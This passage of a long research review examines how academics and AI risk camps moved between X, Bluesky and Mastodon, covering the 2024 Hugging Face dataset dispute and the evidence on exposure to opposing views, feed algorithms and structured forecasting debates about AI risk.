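A new account starts with no contacts. Quelle and colleagues measured the share of their old contacts already on Bluesky that people followed on their first day. For every additional 10 percentage points, people were active on 12.6% more days and wrote 9.6% more posts afterwards. Keen users probably both reconnect faster and stay longer, so reconnecting may not be what keeps people on the platform. Still, successful moves tend to involve reconnecting early, and people can only reconnect with contacts who have also moved. If few computer scientists moved, a sociologist who rebuilds her old network will end up with fewer computer scientists in it than before.

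An earlier move shows how often the rebuilding fails. After Musk bought Twitter, thousands of academics added their names to public lists and moved to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 of them for a year. In November 2022, 7,505 posted on Mastodon, but by October 2023 only 2,398 did. Of the 3,131 whose Twitter accounts the researchers could trace, about 80% were still posting on Twitter after that, and only 7.4% had stayed on Mastodon while their Twitter accounts went quiet or private.

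These volunteers were well connected to one another and had moved together, so even a willing group with good internal ties can return to its old platform. Their existing audience seems to have mattered, since people with more Twitter followers were somewhat more likely to give up on Mastodon, although people with older Twitter accounts and more posts were less likely to. Having a shared place to go also helped. Most information security scholars gathered on one server devoted to their subject, and 41% of them were still active near the end of the year, compared with about a quarter of all the academics. By analogy, a compact AI camp with its own forum could probably move more completely than a diffuse one.

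The two studies measured different things, so they do not show that the move to Bluesky succeeded where the move to Mastodon had failed. Wang and colleagues counted people who were still posting on Mastodon. Quelle and colleagues counted people who had opened a Bluesky account, so their 18% includes any academic who joined after the election and never returned.

### What the movers kept

Most academics who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts. By early 2025, 18.6% had deleted them, compared with 11.5% of academics who had not joined. Quelle and colleagues interpret the kept accounts as multi-homing (keeping active accounts on several platforms at once) and as a precaution against whatever X's owner might do next. Multi-homing also explains why one colleague's move could be enough to prompt another academic to join, because joining didn't require giving up X.

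It is less certain how active the movers remained on X. About two thirds of them had an X account that counted as active, but that seems to mean only that the account's number of posts grew between 2022 and 2025. Someone who stopped posting on X the day she joined Bluesky would still count as active, so at most two thirds could still have been posting on both platforms.

Many academics left X without joining Bluesky. Of the 35,265 who had deleted their X accounts, 74% had no Bluesky account that the researchers could find. A study of migration between two platforms would miss them.

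The difference between academic fields in rates of leaving X is too small to separate them much by itself. As a rough calculation, suppose that everyone who joined Bluesky abandoned X, and that people decided independently. A tie between two people breaks when exactly one of them moves. At the rates above, this would break 34.1% of ties between computer scientists or engineers and social scientists, compared with 26.5% of ties among the computer scientists and engineers and 39.2% among the social scientists. The two within-field figures average 32.9%, only about one percentage point lower than the figure for ties between the fields. The real effect was smaller still, since most movers kept their old accounts. In general, the difference is the square of the gap between the two rates of leaving, so it would be 36 points if 10% of one camp and 70% of another left. Serious sorting therefore needs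 either a much larger gap than the one between these fields or people copying mainly their own side.

### What the platforms became

In politics the gap does seem to have been large. Di Martino and colleagues compared the news sites that drew the most engagement on six platforms during the 2020 and 2024 US elections. They scored similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same sites in the same proportions). Twitter in 2020 was more similar to Bluesky in 2024 (0.61) than to Twitter in 2024 (0.48). No other platform changed as much between the two elections. The similarity between 2020 and 2024 was 0.80 for YouTube, 0.72 for Reddit and 0.66 for Facebook.

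A change in who was posting is a likelier explanation for the shift in Twitter's political mix between 2020 and 2024 than users switching sides. Di Martino and colleagues compared the positions of 6,786 people who posted often in both years. Of those on the left in 2020, 96% were still on the left in 2024, and 87% of those on the right were still on the right. These figures cover only people who stayed, so they don't show whether those who left changed their views. When the researchers combined the users of Bluesky and Twitter in 2024, the mix of left and right looked much like Twitter's in 2020, as it would if one population had split between the two platforms.

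Di Martino and colleagues studied only American elections, make no claim about causes, and did not follow anyone from one platform to another. Their Twitter data end no later than 6 November 2024, before the largest wave of migration to Bluesky, so much of the change must have come from people who left earlier, went elsewhere or stopped posting, or from newcomers on the right.

*Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) calls a platform whose users mostly think alike an "echo platform". In Nguyen's terms, it is closer to an epistemic bubble, because the data show which views are scarce, not whom people distrust. The separation between platforms is also incomplete. In the 2020 data, users of all eight other platforms linked to Twitter more often than chance would predict, so Twitter posts reached people who had no Twitter account.

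Bluesky is one-sided on some subjects. Salloum and colleagues classified users by their stance on ten topics between December 2024 and May 2025. In the discussion of the Trump administration, 82% of users opposed it and 1% supported it, so a user could follow that discussion and rarely encounter a supporter. The figures for Elon Musk were 80% and 1%.

On AI, by contrast, 72% of the about 170,000 users who discussed it were neutral, 27% took one side and 2% took the other. The paper does not identify the sides, although the researchers named one cluster of posts "AI Concerns and Backlash", and other evidence suggests that praise for AI is rare on Bluesky. People only spot-checked the stance labels, and bare headlines often counted as neutral.

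The same users nevertheless split into two groups that seldom reposted each other. On a scale where 1 means no ties between groups, the split scored 0.94, the highest average for any of the topics. Because 93% of one group and 70% of the other were neutral about AI, the groups do not look like supporters and opponents. One might consist of people who share research and the other of artists and general users, but nobody has checked. Sparse networks like this one also tend to score high, and Salloum and colleagues did not compare it with randomised versions. Users who discussed AI overlapped little with those who discussed the other topics, so findings about Trump and Musk may not apply to AI, even on the same platform.

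### Why AI developers stayed on X

While many academics opened accounts elsewhere, AI developers kept talking to each other on X. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers at Chinese laboratories had joined them there. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began posting again that year after a long absence. This whole group is a tiny part of X's audience, and X is no longer the largest service of its kind. In January 2026, Meta's Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users and X had 125 million.

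This group of AI developers was already influential on Twitter before Musk bought the platform. He completed the purchase a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people who then raced to build AI were already in touch there. The mechanism behind the academic departures could also explain why the developers stayed. If people are more likely to leave when their contacts do, a tightly connected group can stay for years when few of its members leave. Axios gives no figures for how many AI developers left, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

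This would leave X as a meeting place where some camps are underrepresented. An AI ethics scholar who leaves X stops seeing posts by the developers whose work she criticises, just when they are discussing it most freely, and developers who never open Bluesky miss her criticism. X still has critics, though. The mapping project described earlier found pessimists and sceptics among its 740 accounts, and Jacob Coxon chose X for his warning. AI ethics is the camp most likely to have thinned out there, but even that is a guess based on the behaviour of academic fields.

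### The Hugging Face dispute

Some AI developers tried Bluesky in late 2024, but a dispute soon discouraged them. On 26 November, Daniel van Strien of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research. The posts were public, but the dataset included account names, and nobody had asked their owners for permission. He received hundreds of angry replies. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reported that he removed the dataset the next day and apologised.

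In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, an AI practitioner who was caught up in the quarrel recorded death threats as well as arguments about consent. Only 10% to 20% of the critics he looked at were either artists and writers who had joined Bluesky to keep their work out of AI training or people who feared losing control of sexual posts. Most of the rest had ordinary profiles, so the anger was not confined to one profession.

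The argument then spread to X. People with accounts on two platforms can carry ideas between camps, but in this case they spread a provocation. According to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, many people were using both platforms, and some X users thought the outrage was funny. Others published larger collections of posts, including one of nearly 300 million with a description that mocked anyone who objected.

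Members of one camp took different sides. Margaret Mitchell, who co-authored *Stochastic Parrots* and had objected to the pause letter, was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. She praised her colleague's response and called for informed consent, and someone soon asked her to deal with the next dataset.

The more lasting result was a set of blocklists. Any Bluesky user can publish a list of accounts, and others can mute or block everyone on it at once. Users put the practitioner and Hugging Face employees, including some who had nothing to do with the dataset, on lists of AI accounts to block. He made his own list of accounts he judged both hostile to AI and abusive. One person with about 20,000 followers boasted about being on it, and others asked to be added.

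A shared blocklist can turn distrust into a lack of contact. One person decides that certain accounts are not worth hearing, and subscribers apply that decision to people they have never met. An echo chamber, where people distrust outsiders, then becomes a bubble as well, because subscribers no longer see even the reasonable posts from listed accounts. The clearest case is lists made by employer, which block people regardless of what they have written. People also had good reasons to use blocklists, since someone receiving threats has no obligation to talk to anyone.

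It is unclear how much contact the lists prevented. No reports of the dispute include how many people subscribed, or how many of the blocked accounts they would otherwise have read. In Galbiati and colleagues' data from a few months earlier, most Bluesky blocks were between people with no recent contact. Several AI developers said they would stay away from Bluesky for a while, including one who had hoped it would become "the next data twitter". The practitioner himself decided to keep using both platforms because the people he wanted to talk to were on both.

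### When the dissenters leave

Departures may change a group's views as well as its size. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. When a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy, its most doubtful members are the most likely to leave, so those who remain are more committed on average. In the same way, r/singularity may have become more sceptical when its enthusiasts left.

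Suppose five AI ethics scholars and five developers talk on one platform, and each rates the harm done by present AI systems from 0 to 10. The scholars all choose 8 and the developers all choose 4, so the average is 6. If three scholars leave, the average falls to 5.1, even though nobody has changed their mind. The two remaining scholars may then look like eccentrics and go quiet, so that anyone undecided hears mostly one side. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* recommends tolerating a dissenter well past the point where expulsion seems justified, because once the dissenter is gone, the next most moderate member becomes the new oddball.

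Yudkowsky supports the idea with examples rather than data. The followers who stayed with the novelist Ayn Rand after a scandal were those who believed in her most. On a mailing list he belonged to, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the list's politics moved left. He set out to explain why believers become more fervent when a prophecy fails, but this may happen less often than he assumed. A reader's comment under his post quotes a 2011 Slate article, which reported that later studies had found no surge in recruiting after failed prophecies and that most groups adjusted their beliefs only slightly.

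Two bans on Reddit offer a partial test. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their loneliness. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Both communities moved to their own websites. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after, and used usernames to identify some of the people who moved.

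| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting before the move | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting after the move | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Average posts per person on Reddit, all members | 37 | 20 |
| Average posts per person on Reddit, identified movers | 127 | 320 |

The moves filtered both communities heavily. The people who followed r/Incels to its new site had been about 16 times as active on Reddit as the average member. The new site had an eighth as many people posting, but they wrote slightly more posts in total. Identified movers in both communities typically posted less than before, so the rise in posts per person came from casual members leaving and fewer newcomers arriving.

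Whether the remaining discussion became more extreme depends on the community. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured toxicity in posts that mentioned a community's favourite targets, such as "leftists" for Trump's supporters. In the r/The_Donald community, the share of these posts that were toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points right after the move, a 42% increase over its earlier average. It then began to decline relative to its earlier trend, so part of the rise may have been temporary. In the r/Incels community, which had lost a much larger share of its members, toxicity did not change significantly. Both communities mentioned their favourite targets less often after the move.

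The bans therefore support Yudkowsky's idea about who remains, but give mixed support to his idea about what happens next. They are an imperfect test of both, because very active members are not necessarily extreme, and the new sites had looser rules than Reddit, which could have made posts more toxic regardless of who wrote them. The Reddit users also lost their forum, whereas the AI ethics scholars who left X could have stayed.

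The academic departures do not fit the idea neatly either. Yudkowsky expects the lukewarm to leave first, but the academics who left for Bluesky were unusually active and outspoken. These academics, who may have been dissenters on X, became the committed core on Bluesky. If AI critics followed the same pattern, X would have lost its most energetic critics of AI to Bluesky, where few developers would have joined them to answer back, and cooling could then happen on both platforms at once.

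### What it would take to follow the camps

None of these studies follows AI risk camps from one platform to another. To do that, researchers would need a list of people whose camp was known before they moved, preferably from their papers or a questionnaire, and would have to find their accounts on X, Bluesky, Threads and the forums. Quelle and colleagues' matching method should work for academics, who mostly use their own names. It would work less well for accelerationists, because many write under pseudonyms and may use a different one on each site.

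The researchers would also need dated lists of whom these people followed and blocked, including the blocklists they subscribed to. They could then count how many ties between camps broke when someone moved and how many reappeared on the new platform. Bluesky makes this information public. For X, they would have to reconstruct or buy it, and data from before 2023 may be unavailable. A short survey of what people read on each platform would identify those who still visit X every day but no longer post.

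Finally, the study would have to measure each person's views several times, including those of people who never moved. If opinion on X became more favourable to AI while the people who stayed kept their views, departures and new arrivals would explain the change. If the people who stayed became more favourable after critics among their contacts left, and similar people whose critical contacts stayed did not, that would be the first direct evidence of evaporative cooling in an AI camp.

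## What exposure to opposing views does

Worries about platform sorting rest on the belief that people grow more extreme when they hear only their own side, and that hearing the other side moderates them. Researchers have tested this belief repeatedly, mostly on American party politics, and found little support for it. Contact with opposing views usually changes opinions very little in either direction. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on the AI risk camps, apart from organised discussions between forecasters who disagree about AI, so these results apply to the camps only by inference.

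Exposure to opposing views could change people's opinions, make them less hostile to their opponents, or teach them their opponents' arguments. Correcting errors depends most on learning the arguments. A safety researcher who moves towards the AI ethics view has corrected an error only if that view was right, and one who comes to like ethicists may still not know what they think she has got wrong. If she can state their argument accurately, she can at least check it. Yet researchers measure opinions and hostility far more often than knowledge of opposing arguments.

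### Knowing the other side's reasons

Shortly before the 1996 US presidential election, the political scientist Diana Mutz asked a random sample of Americans to name up to three people with whom they discussed politics and say how much they agreed with each. She also asked for reasons why someone might support each side of several controversies, and coders counted the legitimate ones. She repeated the survey in 2020, with the same questions and the same number of weeks before the election, and reported the results in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025).

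In both years, the gap between the number of reasons people could give for their own side and for the other was smaller among those whose discussion partners leaned towards the other side than among those surrounded by allies. The average gap more than doubled between the two surveys.

Americans talked to about as many opponents as before. The average number of discussion partners rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and almost all of the increase was in partners who agreed with the respondent. Respondents could give many more reasons for their own positions than in 1996 but, at most, slightly more for opposing ones. They gave fewer reasons for supporting the other side's presidential candidate, though some may have been unwilling to admit that such reasons exist.

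After 1996, Mutz had assumed that contact with opponents made people tolerant, meaning willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they dislike. Using both surveys, she found that the number of allies predicted tolerance better, and that people with more allies were less tolerant. Political tolerance fell by about 9%, although contact with opponents had not declined. If AI camps work similarly, counting the ties between them could miss the problem. Suppose a safety researcher had two colleagues in AI ethics in 2019 and still has two, but has gained thirty in AI safety since ChatGPT's release. Most of the arguments she hears will now come from her own side.

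The surveys cannot show whether talking mostly to allies makes people intolerant or whether intolerant people seek out allies. They also provide little evidence about social media, because only 2% of the discussion partners in 2020 came from online sources.

Hearing both sides may also make people less politically active. People whose discussion partners were more like-minded were more likely to vote and to take part in politics in other ways, which suggests that the conversations that prepare people to act differ from those that teach them what opponents think. One proposed solution is a division of labour between committed advocates and open-minded people who listen to both sides. Mutz, replying to critics of her earlier book, objected that it is hard to see how the advocates would benefit from other people's listening. The same objection applies to an AI movement whose organisers rarely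 speak to anyone outside it.

### Whether opposing views backfire

Contact with opposing views could also do harm. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, in October 2017, they offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. When participants accepted, they did not know that the account would repost 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and nonprofits on the opposing side. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts.

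Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, on a seven-point scale built from ten policy questions. The average would shift by about the same amount if one Republican in eight moved a full point. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be chance.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly, and note that the effect grew with compliance. Most of that growth is arithmetic. Their method assumes that the account influenced only people who complied, so it divides the average effect by the share who did. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer, 121 answered some but not all of the questions correctly:

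0.12 ÷ (121 / 316) ≈ 0.31

This matches the figure they report for that group. A stricter definition of compliance means dividing by a smaller number of people, which raises the estimate even if reading more posts had no additional effect. The assumption is also doubtful, because someone who missed one question had presumably still read many of the posts. I consider 0.12 the more reliable figure.

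Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for the same reaction and did not find it. They defined backlash as a change in the direction opposite to the evidence. For evidence in favour of a policy, that means:

support after seeing the evidence < support without seeing it

Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions, so the researchers compared the averages of randomly assigned groups. They looked most closely at people who already disagreed with the evidence, because theories of backlash predict it among such people.

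In one of their three experiments, 1,170 people recruited online watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Some saw two videos in favour of raising it, some saw two against, and some saw one of each. The table compares the first two groups with the third on the hourly minimum wage they said they wanted afterwards.

| View beforehand | After two videos in favour | After two videos against |
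|---|---|---|
| Opposed to a higher wage | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| In between | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| In favour of a higher wage | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the videos they watched, though the 60-cent rise among opponents was only weakly significant. People who disagreed at the start still disagreed afterwards.

In another experiment, in June 2016, Guess and Coppock showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented academic article on gun control. This was in the weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Views on specific policies barely changed. On a general question about stricter laws, however, evidence against gun control reduced support by about 8 percentage points among people who favored gun control, even though they had the most reason to resist it. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

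The third experiment was an updated version of a well-known one from 1979, in which students read mixed evidence on the death penalty and became more extreme in their views. The new version had 683 participants with clear views on the subject. On a seven-point scale of belief that the death penalty reduces crime, participants averaged 4.13 after reading two reports that it does and 3.13 after reading two inconclusive reports.

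These averages could hide some people who did react against the evidence. One pair of opposed minimum wage videos left opinions more spread out than videos with no argument did, which could mean that some people moved against the evidence or only that some moved further than others. Still, in a larger set of experiments reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire either.

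The two sets of results are compatible because the participants saw different things. Guess and Coppock's participants saw an argument or a finding once, often from an apparently neutral source. Bail and colleagues' participants saw a month of posts from the other party's leaders and supporters, and may have reacted to the source, as members of an echo chamber would. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has varied only the source while holding the message and the duration fixed. Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause either, and they mention that seeing more political content of any kind might have had the same effect.

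### Subscribing to the other side's news

The Twitter experiment paid people to read posts they might otherwise have avoided. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) instead offered some participants subscriptions to news outlets, without paying them to accept. He recruited Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018, and 37,494 completed the first survey. At the end of it, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, another third saw buttons for conservative ones, such as Fox News, and the rest saw none. About half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, and 17,635 people answered a second survey about two months later.

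People read the other side's news when it appeared in their feeds. Those offered opposing outlets visited the outlets' websites 79% more often over the next two weeks, an increase of only 1.3 visits. Their political opinions did not change. The opinions of people offered liberal outlets and those offered conservative outlets differed by 0.005 standard deviations, and Levy could rule out an effect larger than 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Neither group showed signs of a backlash.

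People offered outlets from the opposing side were slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered outlets from their own side. They scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of hostility, and the estimated difference for those who subscribed was 0.06. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth toward each party, the offer narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 0.58 degrees. That gap had widened by between 4 and 11 degrees over the previous 20 years. More than half the original sample skipped the second survey, so the people who remained may not be typical.

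The part of the index that changed most was a question on whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view, and this is the most useful clue about error correction. Levy suggests that participants had learned some of the other party's arguments and better understood why it held its positions, but didn't find the arguments strong enough to change their own. A test of eight factual questions showed no strong effect on knowledge, but it covered facts in the news rather than the other party's reasons. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people can feel that they understand an argument they would describe wrongly. Asking them to write the argument down, as Mutz did, would have been a better test.

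Levy attributes the difference between the Facebook and Twitter results partly to choice. A conservative who gets angry at MSNBC would probably decline to subscribe to it, but might keep following a liberal account if paid to. On this view, the Facebook experiment measured the effect on people willing to hear the other side, while the Twitter experiment also included people who were not.

A much larger experiment reduced like-minded content instead of offering opposing content. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran it with Facebook's parent company, Meta, during the 2020 election campaign and reported it in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*. For three months, they reduced the share of content from like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for a randomly chosen part of the 23,377 users in the study. The share from opposing sources rose from 21% to 28%. The change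 had no measurable effect on eight outcomes chosen in advance, including hostility between the parties, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

The result counts strongly against the idea that like-minded feeds are a large cause of polarisation in the short term. It is compatible with the small fall in hostility that Levy found, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, and Levy's were half that size or less. Neither experiment can show what years in a like-minded feed would do. Nyhan's participants were also adults with settled loyalties in the middle of a presidential campaign, which is a poor time to look for changes of mind.

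### What feeds select

People who follow opposing outlets on social media may still see few of their posts. Levy used a browser extension to record what appeared in some participants' feeds, and found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones even after they had subscribed to both. This filtering explained more of the difference in what they saw than their reluctance to subscribe to opposing outlets did. Facebook may not have intended this, since an algorithm that favours what a user has clicked on before will tend to produce the same result. Levy also found weak evidence that people offered subscriptions to opposing outlets used Facebook less, which, if true, would give a company that wants to keep people on its site a reason to filter.

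Feeds also select for tone. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X, without the company's cooperation, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of 35 posts in their "For You" feed. Software picked out the political posts and scored them for hostility to the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes. Before the posts appeared on screen, the extension moved the hostile ones down the feed for some participants and up for others.

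The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. The change was larger than the one Levy found and took much less time, although the two studies' measures are not identical. Ten days is also too short to show whether the change lasts. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their hostility, not by which party wrote them, so the result concerns the tone of political content more than contact with opponents. A person could become less hostile simply because she no longer saw her own side's angriest posts.

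Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's whole algorithm in a 2023 experiment, published in Nature in 2026. They randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and users began to follow some of those activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, probably because users kept following the accounts they had found through it.

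X's feed changed opinions, while the changes to Facebook's feed had not. The experiments also differed in year and method, and one tested a feed that leaned towards one side. The X result matters for AI discourse because many AI developers and accelerationists talk there. If X's algorithm promotes one camp's posts, a newcomer could follow a few of that camp's accounts in her first month and still be reading them years later. No one has measured which AI camps the algorithm favours.

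### How wider contact can divide people

All these experiments study how contact affects individuals. Petter Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) simulates how it might affect a whole society. In the simulation, wider contact creates opposed blocs even though each conversation makes the two people in it more alike.

Each simulated person has a fixed party and several other traits that can change, such as opinions and tastes. At each step, one person meets another and may copy one of the other's traits. The more traits they already share, the more likely this is. No one changes a trait in order to differ from someone else. The main setting is how often people meet someone from outside their own neighbourhood.

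When people meet only their neighbours, each neighbourhood develops its own mix of traits. Suppose two towns, Easton and Weston, each contain equal numbers of supporters of two parties, the Reds and the Blues. After years of talking locally, everyone in Easton supports nuclear power and everyone in Weston opposes it. Views on nuclear power now differ by town but not by party, since half the Reds and half the Blues are on each side. An Easton Red who argues with a Weston Red about nuclear power still belongs to the same party as him, and she agrees with the Blues in her own town about nuclear power.

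Now the internet connects the towns. An Easton Red and a Weston Red share a party, so one can persuade the other, and the same goes for the Blues. An Easton Red and a Weston Blue have nothing in common and ignore each other. Over time, each party converges on one view. The two views may be the same, but if the Reds settle on supporting nuclear power and the Blues on opposing it, Reds and Blues no longer have anything in common, so they can't influence each other and the division becomes permanent. With dozens of opinions and tastes instead of one, some will almost certainly line up with party, and each one that does makes it more likely that another will.

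Local differences had limited division in the simulation by giving people something in common with members of the other party. Wider contact between towns removed those differences, and the society split. This is the opposite of the echo chamber theory, in which isolation causes division.

A simulation shows only that a mechanism is possible. Real people do sometimes react against others, and party loyalties can change. In Mutz's surveys, Americans who had more discussion partners had mostly added allies, which fits the model, but hardly any of those partners came from the internet, which fits it less well. People may also copy opinions from posts they read but never discuss, and the surveys would not have recorded this.

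### What opponents talk about

Whether contact helps or harms may depend on what people talk about. Erik Santoro and David Broockman tested this in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022). They paired Democrats and Republicans who were strangers, randomly assigned each pair a topic, and had them talk by video call.

In one experiment, some pairs of people from opposing parties described their idea of a perfect day. These conversations greatly reduced dislike of the other party, but the effect had faded when the researchers checked again later. In a second experiment, other pairs discussed a subject they disagreed on, such as why each supported their own party, and these conversations did not reduce hostility. Neither experiment changed participants' support for democratic norms much.

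Hostility therefore fell when the conversation gave people no chance to learn the other side's political arguments, and stayed the same when it did give them that chance. If reducing hostility were the only goal, opponents should avoid politics, but that would not correct anybody's mistakes. The disagreeing pairs may have learned a lot about each other's reasons without liking each other any better. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants to explain the other party's position before and after the call.

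### What carries over to AI risk

Nearly all of this research concerns people who have belonged to a party for years. Views on AI risk are newer and less tied to party. After Jacob Coxon's warning, politicians from both parties called for action, and Bristow and colleagues describe many people whose opinions match no single camp. Some of the findings about politics should still apply to AI, but those that depend on party loyalty may not.

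The finding that people move towards evidence will probably carry over best to AI risk. It held for supporters and opponents of several policies, and it does not depend on party. How far people move may depend on how settled their views are. Guess and Coppock's participants changed their minds more about the minimum wage than about gun control, which the country was then debating. Most people have spent less time thinking about AI catastrophe than about guns, so a good argument may move them further. Mutz's doubt about reaching committed advocates applies most to the best-known members of each camp, who have defended their positions in public for years.

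Feeds should filter posts about AI risk too, because an algorithm that ranks posts by past clicks will work the same way on any subject. A safety researcher who follows ten FAccT scholars on X but rarely clicks on their posts may soon see very few of them. She would look well connected in a study of who follows whom, but she would still be in something close to an epistemic bubble. A chronological feed or a newsletter would avoid this.

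The small reductions in hostility are less certain to transfer, since researchers measured feelings about political parties. Still, the conversation experiments suggest that safety and ethics researchers who eat together at a joint conference like IASEAI's may well come to distrust each other less, even if they don't talk about AI. Where distrust is the obstacle, this could be a useful first step. But if the effect fades as it did between Democrats and Republicans, the meal will help only if they discuss the evidence soon afterwards.

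There is less reason to expect the AI camps to react as the Republicans did on Twitter. That reaction occurred in only one party, its cause is unknown, and Levy found nothing similar in a larger sample. Filling an ethics scholar's feed with accelerationist posts could still provoke it, which is a reason to choose a camp's careful writers over its loudest ones.

Törnberg's mechanism depends on an identity that people will not give up. For most people, an AI camp is not yet such an identity, but a political party often is. If one party came to favour AI development and the other restraint, opinions on data centres, open models, copyright and extinction could all divide along party lines, even though holding one of these opinions doesn't logically require holding the others. Meeting more people from other places would then speed up this division.

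The political experiments provide the least evidence on whether exposure teaches people the opposing argument, and the evidence on AI is not much better. Severin Field's survey shows that many AI experts don't know a basic part of the safety camp's case, but not whether exposure would teach it to them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by recruiting people from AI safety and AI ethics, giving a random half of each group two months of the other camp's best newsletters, and then asking everyone to write the strongest version of the other camp's argument. Members of that camp would grade the answers, mixed with some by their own colleagues, without knowing who wrote each one. If the newsletter readers' answers were no better than those of people who had received nothing, more exposure of this kind would be unlikely to help either camp find its errors.

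## What happens when AI risk camps argue in structured settings

Twice since 2022, researchers have offered money to people who disagree about AI risk in return for exchanging arguments for weeks or months, and recorded how far their forecasts moved. These projects provide direct evidence of how structured argument affects views on AI risk, but the participants were mostly forecasters and people close to AI safety. Nobody appears to have run a comparable project between AI safety and AI ethics, or with accelerationists.

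### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Participants therefore had a financial reason to argue well and to understand the opposing case.

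Experts and superforecasters differed more about AI than about any other danger. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Their estimates for a lesser catastrophe caused by AI were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

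Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. An epistemic bubble would produce that mistake, because someone who mostly hears from worried colleagues will assume that worry is common. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, wherever they get their information.

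Several participants blamed the format. One wrote under the institute's announcement that he had often changed his mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. He also said he felt no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

The experts' views may not reflect what AI researchers in general believe. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between the groups is partly a gap between people near the AI safety camp and people outside it. A commenter also gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

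### How the forecasts held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

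| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

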